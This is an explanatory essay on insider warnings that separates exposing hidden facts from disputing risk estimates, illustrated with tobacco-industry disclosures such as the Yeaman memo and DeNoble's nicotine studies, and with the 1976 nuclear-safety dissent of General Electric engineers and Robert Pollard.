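# Hidden facts and disputed risks: two grounds for insider warnings, from tobacco to AI

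## What separates exposing a hidden fact from disputing a risk

An insider warning is a public statement by a current or former employee that the employer's work endangers others. Employees have issued such warnings about cigarettes, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), on two grounds. Some expose a fact that the company knew and hid, as the tobacco insiders did. Others dispute how large a danger is, or whether anyone should accept it, as a group of General Electric engineers did over reactor safety and as many people leaving AI companies do now. The insider has to show different things on each ground, so a listener should ask for different things before believing the warning.

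Suppose a company sells a battery that stores electricity in people's homes, and two former engineers warn about it. The first says, "They had the test results showing that it catches fire, and they denied them." This is a concealment claim, meaning a claim that the company knew a fact that mattered to others and hid or denied it. The second says, "They put the odds of a fire at one in a million per battery per year, and I put them at one in a thousand." This is a risk-judgment claim, meaning a claim that a harm is more likely, more severe or less acceptable than the company holds. With 100,000 batteries installed, the company expects one fire in ten years, while the second engineer expects a hundred every year.

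### How the usual definition of whistleblowing treats each warning

Researchers most often use the definition of whistleblowing from Near and Miceli (1985). *Organizational Dissidence* defines it as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act on it. The engineer's disclosure of the denied test results easily fits this definition, because most people would call it immoral to tell buyers that a battery passed a test it had failed.

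The warning about odds fits less well, because the engineer has no hidden practice to disclose. The company has stated its estimate, and the engineer thinks it is wrong. Near and Miceli draw their line at legitimacy, a concept they take from the sociologist Max Weber. An activity is legitimate when members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to carry it out. Near and Miceli write that members who merely suggest improvements to actions they dislike are engaged in "some other form of dissidence". A company has the authority to estimate the hazards of its own product. The engineer could still qualify by arguing that it is immoral to sell a battery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire, and Near and Miceli do allow that illegitimacy depends on who is judging. But that argument assumes the engineer's estimate is correct, which the company disputes.

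Other definitions vary in breadth. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, requires a disclosure of "significant wrongdoing", and a textbook page, Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, requires a justified belief that the wrongdoing is serious. Hersh (2001), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, has a broader definition that includes activities "believed to be dangerous", which would cover the engineer with the odds. Martin (1996), in *Critics of pesticides*, objects that the narrow definition leaves out most dissenting experts, and prefers to study their treatment as the suppression of dissent.

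The narrow picture matches the famous cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing (23%), followed by safety violations (20%), and at least 90% of the whistleblowers had "complete knowledge", meaning they knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. A person can have that kind of knowledge about a fraud, but not about a one-in-a-thousand chance. The lists include only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so the figures better reflect what the word "whistleblower" has come to mean than how often employees dispute a risk.

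### What a concealment claim has to establish

A concealment claim holds only if four things are true:

1. There is a fact.
2. The company knew it.
3. The company hid it or denied it.
4. It mattered to people whom the company kept ignorant.

Take away any one of them and the charge fails, though the insider may still have something to complain about.

If a faulty test rig, rather than the battery, started the fires, then the result the company denied was false. Its secrecy may look bad, but it hid no danger, because the hidden fact the engineer alleged did not exist.

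If the batteries do burn but a supplier ran the only test and never passed on the result, the company did not know of the danger and so concealed nothing. It may still have been careless, since it could have run its own tests. Real disputes on this point are often about whose knowledge counts as the company's. A technician may have watched the fire, or a manager may have received the report and left it unread. The insider therefore needs both the test result and evidence of who in the company knew of it or received it, such as a memo, the minutes of a meeting or a name on a distribution list.

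If a company printed the fire results in the installation manual and sent them to the regulator, it has hidden nothing, and an engineer who still wants the battery off the market is disputing a risk. Silence is harder to judge than denial, because every company keeps most of its records private. In *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies written for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff writes that people with relevant information often refuse to disclose it because it might reveal proprietary secrets or turn public opinion against them. A company can keep the battery's chemistry private to protect a trade secret, but if it withholds the fire tests because they would scare buyers, it is concealing the results.

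The last condition is not met if the battery that burned was a prototype that never left the laboratory and shared no parts with the model on sale, because the result would not have changed any outsider's decision.

An insider who establishes all four has shown that the company hid something people had reason to know, but not how dangerous the product is. A company might hide a test in which one battery in 50,000 smoked, and the battery might still be safer than the generator it replaced.

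### Three disputes inside a risk judgment

Someone who says "They put the odds at one in a million and I put them at one in a thousand" may be disagreeing about what the evidence is, what probability it supports, or what probability is acceptable.

A dispute over evidence is about what the observations show. Martin describes the case of Melvin Reuber, a pathologist at a research centre of the US National Cancer Institute. In the late 1970s Reuber reviewed the institute's own studies of rodents exposed to chemicals and disagreed with the results in 16 of 18 cases, finding cancers that earlier readers had missed. In his pesticide work he often diagnosed tumours as malignant where industry scientists had called them benign. His director, Michael Hanna, attacked him in 1981 over his re-reading of the tests on malathion and related chemicals. Hanna estimated that reading 24,000 slides at five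 minutes each would have taken 333 days, and said the slide repository's records showed no such stay. Reuber and other pathologists held that most slides take far less time. The two sides were arguing about how to read slides that both could examine. Martin, who describes his own account as partisan, adds that some industry scientists may have committed fraud, and that fraud later came to light in some cases. Where fraud had occurred, the scientific dispute also involved a claim of concealment.

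People can also agree on every observation and still disagree about the odds of a fire. Say the company has run 1,000 batteries for a year without one. If the company is right that the odds are one in a million per battery per year, a clean record is almost certain. If the engineer is right that they are one in a thousand, the probability of a clean record is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The test therefore favours the company's figure by less than three to one. At the engineer's odds, it would take about 3,000 battery-years for the chance of seeing no fires to fall to 5%. Ruling out odds worse than one in a million by the same standard would take about three million battery-years without a fire.

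No company has three million battery-years of experience with a new product, so it has to get its figure from another source, such as a model of how cells fail or its engineers' judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an analyst can treat a component's failure rate as known when it is inferred from long and well-documented use, but experts' estimates for a new type of component remain uncertain and need continual updating. Fischhoff likewise separates accepted facts from the "educated intuitions of scientists", which later work is more likely to overturn. Severity is also hard to estimate, because a laboratory fire in one battery gives only indirect evidence of what a fire would do in an occupied house.

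Even if the engineer and the company agree that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the engineer may still want the battery withdrawn and the company may still want to sell it. Of the three disputes, only this one is purely about values. An encyclopedia entry, *Risk Ethics*, gives a comparable case from driving. A one in ten chance of running over a pedestrian is intolerable and a one in a billion chance is acceptable, since otherwise nobody could drive, but it is far from clear where the line between them should fall. More tests of the battery would not help to draw that line, because it depends on such things as who benefits, who bears the danger and whether they agreed to it.

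Values also affect how people read evidence. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Delaying a sound aircraft is a much smaller mistake than flying a faulty one, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence of a defect than a scientific journal would require. Similarly, an engineer worried about a house fire and a manager worried about a needless recall may draw different conclusions from the same ambiguous test without either being dishonest. Choices of method and background assumption carry similar risks. Still, more observation could narrow disputes over evidence and probability. Many public arguments combine disputes over evidence, probability and values, and in Fischhoff's view few risk controversies are only about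 the size of the risk.

### The open-files test

A fairly good way to tell the two grounds apart is to ask whether publishing all the company's records would settle the dispute. For the denied test results it usually would, because anyone could check whether the files contain reports of the fires and show who received them. For the disputed odds, the two sides would still disagree about the failure model after reading every page. Access to the slides did not end the disagreement between Reuber and his critics.

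The test has a limit, because internal records can also change a risk estimate. Suppose the files include an unpublished trial covering 3,000 battery-years, with three fires. That is the expected number at the engineer's odds. At the company's odds, the expected number is 0.003, and the chance of three or more is about one in 200 million. Publishing the trial would nearly settle what had looked like a difference of opinion. Conversely, the question of what the company knew can remain unresolved even after every file is released, because a report may turn up in the archive with no record of who read it.

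Exposing a hidden fact and disputing a risk are better understood as the ends of a range than as separate categories. Near and Miceli note that an organisation and a whistleblower may disagree because one has additional information or because they use different decision rules. Publishing the organisation's files removes the difference in information but not the difference in decision rules. Where a dispute falls on the range depends on how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Outsiders often cannot judge this without seeing the files, but an insider who has seen them can.

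### Mixed claims, and why to classify claims rather than people

In a mixed claim, the insider says both that the company hid a fact and that the danger is greater, or less acceptable, than the company maintains. For example, an insider may charge that a company suppressed its own staff's risk estimate. The estimate's existence is a matter of fact, but its soundness is a matter of judgment.

Small differences in wording can move a claim from disputing a risk towards exposing a hidden fact. Martin mentions Cate Jenkins, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who claimed that chemical industry studies had consciously minimised the hazard from dioxin. Whether the studies minimised the hazard is a dispute over evidence, but by saying "consciously", Jenkins also alleged that the people behind them knew the hazard was greater, and she would have needed a different kind of proof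 for that.

One person often makes several kinds of claim, so sorting people rather than claims would mislead. Near and Miceli note that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation may then report the retaliation, which is a new misdeed needing its own evidence. De Maria goes further, suggesting that "Monday's whistleblower may be Tuesday's petitioner", though he concedes that this is somewhat overstated and rests more on anecdote than on research. The battery engineer could say in one interview that the company hid a test, that its fire model is too optimistic and that no home should contain such a battery. Documents might prove that the company hid the test without supporting the other two claims, and a failure to prove it would not show that the fire model is sound.

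The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, handles its staff's professional disagreements separately from their allegations of misconduct. Under its directive *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), an employee who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position submits a written opinion describing that position, the differing view and the consequences of not adopting that view. A panel of experts independent of the issue reviews the submission and a senior official decides, with a target of 135 business days for the whole process. The programme does not take allegations of fraud, waste, abuse or misconduct. Under the directive, employees send those to bodies such as the agency's Inspector General, who investigates them, instead of including them in the written opinion. The same employee can use both routes. This division only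 roughly matches the one between disputed risks and hidden facts, since plenty of misconduct hides no hazard, but it does assign disputed judgments to experts and questions about what people knew and did to investigators.

The kind of claim also determines what a company can offer in reply.

| | Concealment claim | Risk-judgment claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider asserts | The company knew a fact that mattered to others and hid or denied it | The harm is more likely, more severe or less acceptable than the company holds |
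| What would prove it | Records or testimony showing what the company knew, when it knew, and what it told people | Further tests, experience in use or a better analysis, for evidence and probability; no observation can settle acceptability |
| How the company can answer | Show that the alleged fact is false, that the company did not know it, that it had disclosed it, or that it made no difference to anyone outside | Defend its reading of the evidence or its estimate, or argue that the benefits justify the risk |

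## Tobacco: evidence that companies knew and denied

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Its chairman, Henry Waxman, had called them to a hearing on stricter tobacco regulation, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony*. When a member asked whether nicotine was addictive, Thomas Sandefur of Brown and Williamson replied, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive", and others used almost the same words, as the transcript in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* shows. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds gave a more careful answer, saying that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction" and that there was no intoxication.

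Insiders from two of the companies contradicted those answers. A paralegal copied Brown and Williamson's confidential papers, two scientists described experiments that Philip Morris had kept from being published, and a former Brown and Williamson vice president accused Sandefur of lying. People often cite these disclosures as the model of a concealment claim. The disclosures mostly meet the four conditions for one, but the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

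### The Brown and Williamson papers

Merrell Williams copied thousands of pages of Brown and Williamson's papers while working for a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that represented the company. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes the papers as stolen. The lawyer Dick Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, passed them to Congress. An unknown sender called "Mr. Butts" supplied a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The set arrived less than a month after the executives testified, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*.

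The best-known paper is a memo of 17 July 1963 by Addison Yeaman, the company's general counsel. Yeaman was preparing for the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, which came out six months later. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

The memo is weaker evidence about cancer than about addiction, because Yeaman treated addiction as settled but considered the cancer link probable. He introduced his list of diseases as what he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would say, though Frontline's commentary treats the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Speaking for himself, he wrote that he hoped research would clear smoke of any role in cancer, but that the odds were "greatly against success in that effort".

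In public, the industry admitted neither point. In a November 1963 press release, its trade association, the Tobacco Institute, called for a "crusade for research" and treated the cause of lung cancer as an open question. The companies mostly kept quiet about nicotine. The Surgeon General's committee had asked the industry for any relevant information, but the companies did not share what they knew about nicotine, according to lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, and the committee gave the subject little space in its report. Yeaman, however, had suggested a voluntary warning on cigarette packs and opposed giving smokers assurances that research did not support.

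One lawyer's memo from 1963 alone would be poor evidence of what a company knew in 1994, but the other papers cover much of the time in between. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that employees of Brown and Williamson and its British affiliate, the British American Tobacco Company, studied and commented on nicotine's effects on the body from 1962 to 1984. In August 1979, scientists at the affiliate wrote that they were "searching explicitly for a socially acceptable addictive product", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco's Search for Stronger Nicotine*.

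Outsiders did not have to trust Williams, who had taken the papers without permission. The *JAMA* researchers also drew on documents from Congress and on the private papers of a former officer of the British affiliate. Brown and Williamson went to court to demand its documents back, which suggests they were genuine.

### The rats at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. He later testified in a government lawsuit that the company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without nicotine's effects on the heart and blood vessels (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*). He and his colleague Paul Mele therefore needed a reliable test of whether a rat found a chemical rewarding.

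DeNoble's team ran a line into a vein of each rat and put the animal in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other injected a dose of nicotine. If the rat pressed the second lever more and more often and kept doing so, nicotine was what psychologists call a reinforcer. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage their rats, which made it hard to tell whether the animals wanted nicotine or a meal. DeNoble's team avoided using food by delivering each dose in three to four seconds instead of 11 to 13.

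The rats pressed for nicotine but stopped when the team gave them mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain. They kept pressing when the team gave them hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain, so the reward came from nicotine's action on the brain. Rats work harder for cocaine or amphetamine, which makes nicotine a fairly weak reward, but DeNoble pointed out that alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats.

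The evidence of who in the company knew is unusually good. DeNoble reported to his managers every week and sent them written reports, which the company restricted to senior staff. In late 1982 he presented the work at headquarters in New York, where Ross Millhiser, a top executive, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". A year later Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be president of Philip Morris USA, watched the rats and asked, "Does this mean that it's addicting?" A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The accounts of both conversations come from DeNoble's memory, but the reports and a 1983 memo about the restrictions survive.

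The company also kept the result from other scientists. In January 1983 it allowed DeNoble to submit a paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. They closed the laboratory in April 1984. DeNoble testified that he heard it was closed because his work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. After leaving the company, he submitted the paper again in 1986, but withdrew it when a company lawyer threatened action over his confidentiality agreement. While he still worked there, his managers had also asked him to review public health bodies' statements on addiction as if he were an outside academic. They wanted a reply ready for public use that contained nothing from the Richmond laboratory.

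The study became public in the spring of 1994, when David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), disclosed its existence to Waxman's subcommittee and Waxman released it. Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. But the journal's editor, who had no stake in DeNoble's dispute with the company, confirmed to reporters that it had forced the withdrawal, according to the Deseret News.

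Philip Morris hid the fact that rats will work for nicotine alone because of what it does to their brains. The Deseret News went further than DeNoble himself, reporting that the company's researchers had reached the same conclusion about addiction as the Surgeon General, five years earlier. While at the company, DeNoble wrote memos explaining that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive, and he told Congress, "You cannot prove addiction from a rat", as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. In the same article, a Philip Morris vice president accused him of making his findings more dramatic over time.

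That narrower fact still mattered to people outside the company. The U.S. Surgeon General (1981) had reported mixed results from attempts to get animals to take nicotine and had called for further studies. DeNoble acknowledged that other scientists had published at least three studies of rats taking nicotine, but his experiment was cleaner.

### What Jeffrey Wigand could and could not prove

The Los Angeles Times (1996) called Jeffrey Wigand, Brown and Williamson's former vice president for research and development, the most senior defector in the tobacco industry's history. Lawyers questioned him under oath in Pascagoula, Mississippi, on 29 November 1995, despite the company's efforts to stop him (*Tobacco Informant Questioned*, Roanoke Times, 1995). The state was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers.

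Wigand accused Sandefur of lying to Congress. In a *60 Minutes* interview transcribed by McSpotlight, he said that people inside Brown and Williamson commonly described it as a "nicotine delivery business". The company denied his accusations and called him a liar, but outsiders could compare his account on this point with the company's own papers, which newspapers had been quoting since the previous year. Yeaman's memo showed what a general counsel thought in 1963, while Wigand had worked with Sandefur, who testified in 1994, and could describe how he talked about nicotine. But Wigand was still testifying about another person's belief, which is hard to prove.

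Wigand's charge about coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco, is less well supported. By his account in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a magazine profile reposted by Muckraker Farm, he read a new report on coumarin's carcinogenic effect in late 1992 and asked Sandefur to remove the flavouring. Sandefur answered that this would hurt sales. Wigand then asked the company's toxicologist for a supporting memo, which would have documented what the company knew, but the toxicologist refused. Wigand recorded conversations in a diary within weeks of having them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). The diary is better evidence than a three-year-old memory, but it is still his own account.

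Wigand may also have overstated the charge. He testified in 1995 that the company had put rat poison in pipe tobacco, and a hostile Legal Newsline article cites this against him. He presumably meant coumarin, from which chemists derive some rat poisons. If so, he made the additive sound far worse than a flavouring suspected of causing cancer. He could be reliable on nicotine even if he exaggerated about coumarin, so it makes sense to check the two claims separately.

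### The hazard was already public

These insiders mainly added proof of what the companies knew and intended, because the dangers of cigarettes were already public. The Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer and in 1988 that nicotine is addictive. Smokers who read about Yeaman's memo in the newspaper in June 1994 therefore learned almost nothing new about the risk of smoking. The news was that a cigarette company's chief lawyer had called nicotine addictive 25 years before the Surgeon General did, and that the company's chief executive was still denying it.

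Without that proof, a generous observer could have thought the executives were stubborn or had come to believe their own claims. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, another *JAMA* study of the Brown and Williamson papers, describes a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy for avoiding liability.

The value of the hidden research depended partly on when it became public. If DeNoble's paper had appeared in September 1983 as planned, it would have been evidence about nicotine itself. Experts told the Deseret News that it would have been the first and best study of its kind. Yeaman's view and the research behind it could have informed the Surgeon General's committee, which barely discussed nicotine. By 1994 other scientists had done much of that work independently, and the hidden results were more useful as evidence of how the companies had behaved.

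### The argument over "addictive" and "manipulation"

Johnston's remark about "classic definitions" was not a simple lie, because scientists had long disagreed about what counts as addiction. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. Anyone who thought addiction required intoxication or physical withdrawal could reasonably say that nicotine was not addictive.

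Philip Morris had its own result to support this view. DeNoble's team gave rats nicotine regularly, then took it away, and saw no change in their behaviour. One of DeNoble's managers called this his most important finding for the company and the industry, because drugs that cause physical dependence usually produce withdrawal symptoms. The company's files therefore held evidence on both sides. On the narrow question of whether nicotine met an older definition of addiction, the disagreement between the companies and their critics was partly a matter of judgment.

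The charge that companies manipulated nicotine also mixes fact with interpretation. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II* quotes a 1963 memo in which a Brown and Williamson researcher reported a programme to breed tobacco with "any level of nicotine desired". The memo is strong evidence that the company wanted to control the nicotine level. Calling this manipulation adds the claim that the company wanted control to keep people smoking. Philip Morris described nicotine as part of the taste of cigarettes and one of many reasons people smoke, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

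DeNoble's testimony is better evidence of what Philip Morris intended than of what it sold. His team found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect on rats, and executives discussed using the most rewarding ratio of the two in a new product. He did not know whether the company ever did so. He also testified that he could not remember any company document on nicotine research that mentioned taste.

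The documents weakened the companies' defence because they showed that staff spoke differently in private. If the companies had sincerely believed that nicotine fell outside the proper definition of addiction, their staff should have avoided or qualified the word among themselves too. Yeaman used it without qualification, and so did the British scientists in 1979.

Philip Morris's choice of which results to publish was even more damaging. DeNoble's managers encouraged him to publish only the withdrawal study, which suggested that nicotine was not addictive. They blocked the lever-pressing paper and a study by Mele showing that rats develop tolerance, needing more nicotine to get the same effect. They said that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. DeNoble did not recall anyone telling him that the experiments were bad. The company's outside lawyers saw his results as strengthening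 the case that nicotine is addictive, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only. Privlog*.

The opened files showed that Philip Morris had withheld results that its opponents would have used in the argument over how to define addiction. The files could not settle which definition scientists should use, but people who disagree about a definition in good faith can still publish all the evidence.

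### What the court found

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under civil racketeering law, which required it to prove a scheme to defraud. The companies replied that their public statements about disease and addiction were good-faith opinions, a defence that the U.S. Department of Justice called factually false. In effect, the two sides disagreed about whether the companies had concealed what they knew or had only made a disputed judgment.

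Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. She ordered them to publish corrections on five subjects, which Public Citizen lists: the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine, the lack of any real benefit from "light" and "low tar" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine, and the effects of secondhand smoke. She also found that the companies had "falsely denied that they can and do control" nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction, according to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*.

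She accepted that before 1964 scientists had not yet reached a consensus that smoking causes disease, so a company that doubted the link in the 1950s could have denied it honestly. But she found that the companies had begun a joint campaign to deny the link even though they recognised it in their internal documents. The evidence of deception in those years therefore depended heavily on the internal record.

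DeNoble's role in the trial fits this reasoning. He had a doctorate in experimental psychology and had researched drugs for years, but he testified as a fact witness, not an expert. The government used his testimony to establish what his experiments had found, which executives had heard about them and how the company had stopped him from publishing. The government also cited the company's 1986 letter threatening him as one of the acts that furthered the fraud.

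In May 2009, an appeals court upheld the liability of every defendant except two trade bodies and sent four issues about the final order back to Judge Kessler, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009). The trial record was large but incomplete. In July 2004, before the trial began, the trial court partly granted the government's request to sanction Philip Morris for destroying evidence and found violations by eleven of its executives and officers, according to a U.S. Department of Justice case history.

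## Nuclear power: engineers who disputed the odds

On 2 February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, because they had come to believe nuclear power was too dangerous. Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor were middle managers who had spent most of their careers building and promoting reactors, according to Time's *The San Jose Three*. They told the press they would work full time for a June referendum to curb the building of new reactors in California. In his resignation letter, Minor wrote that reactors, like nuclear weapons, had become "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

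The tobacco insiders had shown that companies denied facts recorded in their own files. The three engineers relied mostly on defects that General Electric and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already knew about, and mainly disputed how likely those defects were to cause a disaster.

### An accident as a matter of time

On 18 February the three testified to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear power for Congress. Its chairman, Senator John Pastore, had been the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades, according to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a critic of the industry (Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*). The engineers argued that defects in design, construction and operation, together with human error, had accumulated until a serious accident was certain, and only its time and place were unknown. The hearings lasted until 4 March, and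 the committee's published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages.

General Electric later answered many of the charges one by one before the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the regulator. The transcript, the committee's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), details these charges. The engineers had pointed to cracks in the feedwater spargers, which are pipes that distribute water inside the reactor, and said that operators could not detect a cracked one while the plant was running. They had also warned of vibration inside the core, cracks in the mechanisms that drive the control rods, and leaching of boron from the rods, which shut a reactor down because boron absorbs neutrons. They considered some of the company's remedies only patches.

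### Robert Pollard and Indian Point

Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer, left the regulator three weeks before the General Electric resignations. He had coordinated the staff's licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor north of New York City. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that he called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". The CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported his charge that an accident there could kill large numbers of people.

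Pollard gave his reasons in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976). One was that after a pipe break, water would collect in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and could submerge valves that operators needed to control the accident. Consolidated Edison, the utility that built the plants, proposed to raise a few of the valve motors above the expected water level and write new procedures for the rest. Pollard asked whether the raised motors would survive an earthquake, and whether the valves left under water might be needed if the accident did not unfold as predicted. He thought it "totally irresponsible" to let Indian Point 2 keep running unchanged until its next refueling.

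Pollard's broadest argument was about backup systems. Designers duplicate a reactor's safety systems so that a single failure cannot disable them, but this protects the public only if the duplicates fail independently. At Indian Point 2, the electrical cables ran through a single tunnel, so one fire might disable both a system and its backup. He could see nothing but "sheer good luck" to prevent a shared failure from causing a very serious accident.

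Pollard also disagreed with his employer about the burden of proof. He wanted the regulator to let a plant run only if there was sound evidence that it was safe, rather than let it run until someone produced sound evidence for closing it. This part of the dispute was about how much doubt about safety the public should have to accept.

Part of Pollard's case, unlike most of the General Electric engineers' case, was that the regulator's staff had concealed facts. The regulator's rules set out four valve arrangements for sealing the pipes that pass through the containment wall, and allowed others only with a specific justification. Many pipes at Indian Point 3 matched none of the four. Pollard wrote that when he asked the staff specialists why they had accepted the design, they told him that they knew it did not meet the criteria, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was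 too late to require changes. In their published evaluation, they had concluded that the design met the "intent" of the criteria and had not mentioned the valves that lacked automatic closure. Pollard charged that the staff had subverted public and licensing-board scrutiny by presenting only the favourable aspects.

Pollard's warning rested partly on hidden facts and partly on a disputed risk. He cited two staff reports, marked for official use only, which he said showed that the staff had accepted some electrical weaknesses because correcting them would take too much time and money. Publishing the reports could show whether he had described them fairly, but it could not settle the dispute over how far apart cables should run.

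### The replies of 1976

General Electric's Gail Ross told the advisory committee that the attempt to discredit the industry had "not come up with a single new issue". He added that the company was not trying to hide anything from the regulator, although it was keeping its internal Reed Report on reactor problems from the public. The regulator had replied similarly to Pollard. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976), its staff had already examined and resolved every safety issue he had raised so far, but he was apparently dissatisfied with the resolutions. In a letter to a congressman that March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) called his technical points "not new". It said a special task group had re-examined them and found that each had received adequate consideration, and it reached the same conclusion about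 the three General Electric engineers' concerns.

Evidence that the regulator already knew about a defect answers a charge of concealment, but it does not show that the defect was safe. It matters that many other engineers had examined the same defects and found them tolerable. But "resolved" meant less than the public might have assumed. In a letter of 16 April 1976, kept in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the advisory committee explained that it had counted some general safety problems as resolved only "in an administrative sense", with technical evaluation and repairs still to come.

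General Electric's detailed replies were stronger. Ron Engel, a licensing manager, told the advisory committee that the company had inspected the spargers at 20 plants and found cracks at six, but that none had failed outright. He conceded that operators could not detect a crack while the plant was running, but said a large opening would show up as uneven power across the core. The company had tested the control-rod drives to up to six times their expected lifetime, and cracks in the drives had never stopped one from working.

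Engel also accused the engineers of technical mistakes. They had blamed vibration for leaking seals on instruments in the core, but he said that the seals also leaked in models that vibrated very little, and that radiation had made them brittle. They had connected a device called the rod block monitor with accidents in which a control rod drops out of the core, but Engel answered that the monitor works only above 30% power, whereas a dropped rod is a significant danger only at low power. If he described their testimony correctly, these errors are a reason to trust the engineers less about how much individual defects matter.

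Yet Engel confirmed much of the engineers' factual evidence, including the cracks in the spargers and the drives. The company had also discovered from operating data that the assumptions in its safety analyses about emergency shutdowns late in a fuel cycle were too favourable. After it corrected the analyses, some plants had to run at reduced power, which Engel called an economic concern and not a safety one. The engineers could take the same discovery as another sign that the designers did not fully understand their reactors, and more records would not have resolved that disagreement.

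Congress asked the advisory committee whether a plant should have to stop operating once it had too many unresolved safety issues. The committee's chairman, Dade Moeller, answered that the type of issue mattered more than the number, since further study would probably show that some had no safety significance (Moeller, in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*). Simple addition partly supports him against the argument from accumulation. If 50 independent defects each added a one in a million chance of a serious accident per year, together they would add one in 20,000, which is far from certainty. The total could be much larger if the defects made one another worse, as when a broken gauge leads an operator to mishandle a stuck valve.

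Consolidated Edison's chairman, Charles Luce, pointed out that Indian Point had run for twelve years without harming the public. Judging whether that is a long time requires an estimate of how often serious accidents are likely to happen.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its estimate

The first official estimates came from asking experts. In 1957 a federal study considered a reactor that lost its cooling water while its emergency cooling and containment also failed, an accident that could kill 3,400 people. Its experts put the chance at about one in a million for each year a reactor operated, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The government conceded at the time that nobody would ever know "the exact magnitude of this low probability".

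The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year, $3 million project with Saul Levine, a government official. No commercial reactor had melted down, so they could not calculate the risk by counting accidents. Instead, they divided possible accidents into smaller failures, estimated how often each happened, and combined the results. They arrived at about one core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, in 20,000 reactor-years.

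The team started with event trees, which are described in the first appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975). An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree is one possible accident, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its frequency. The team used fault trees to estimate the chance that a particular system fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

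A simplified example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts this way once in ten million reactor-years. The analyst repeats the calculation for every path that ends in a melted core and adds up the results.

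Now suppose that one in ten of those pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a fire. The chance that both fail rises to about one in 1,000, and the core melts roughly ten times as often as before. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, and Pollard worried that the cables were vulnerable to one. Such a failure had happened in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems.

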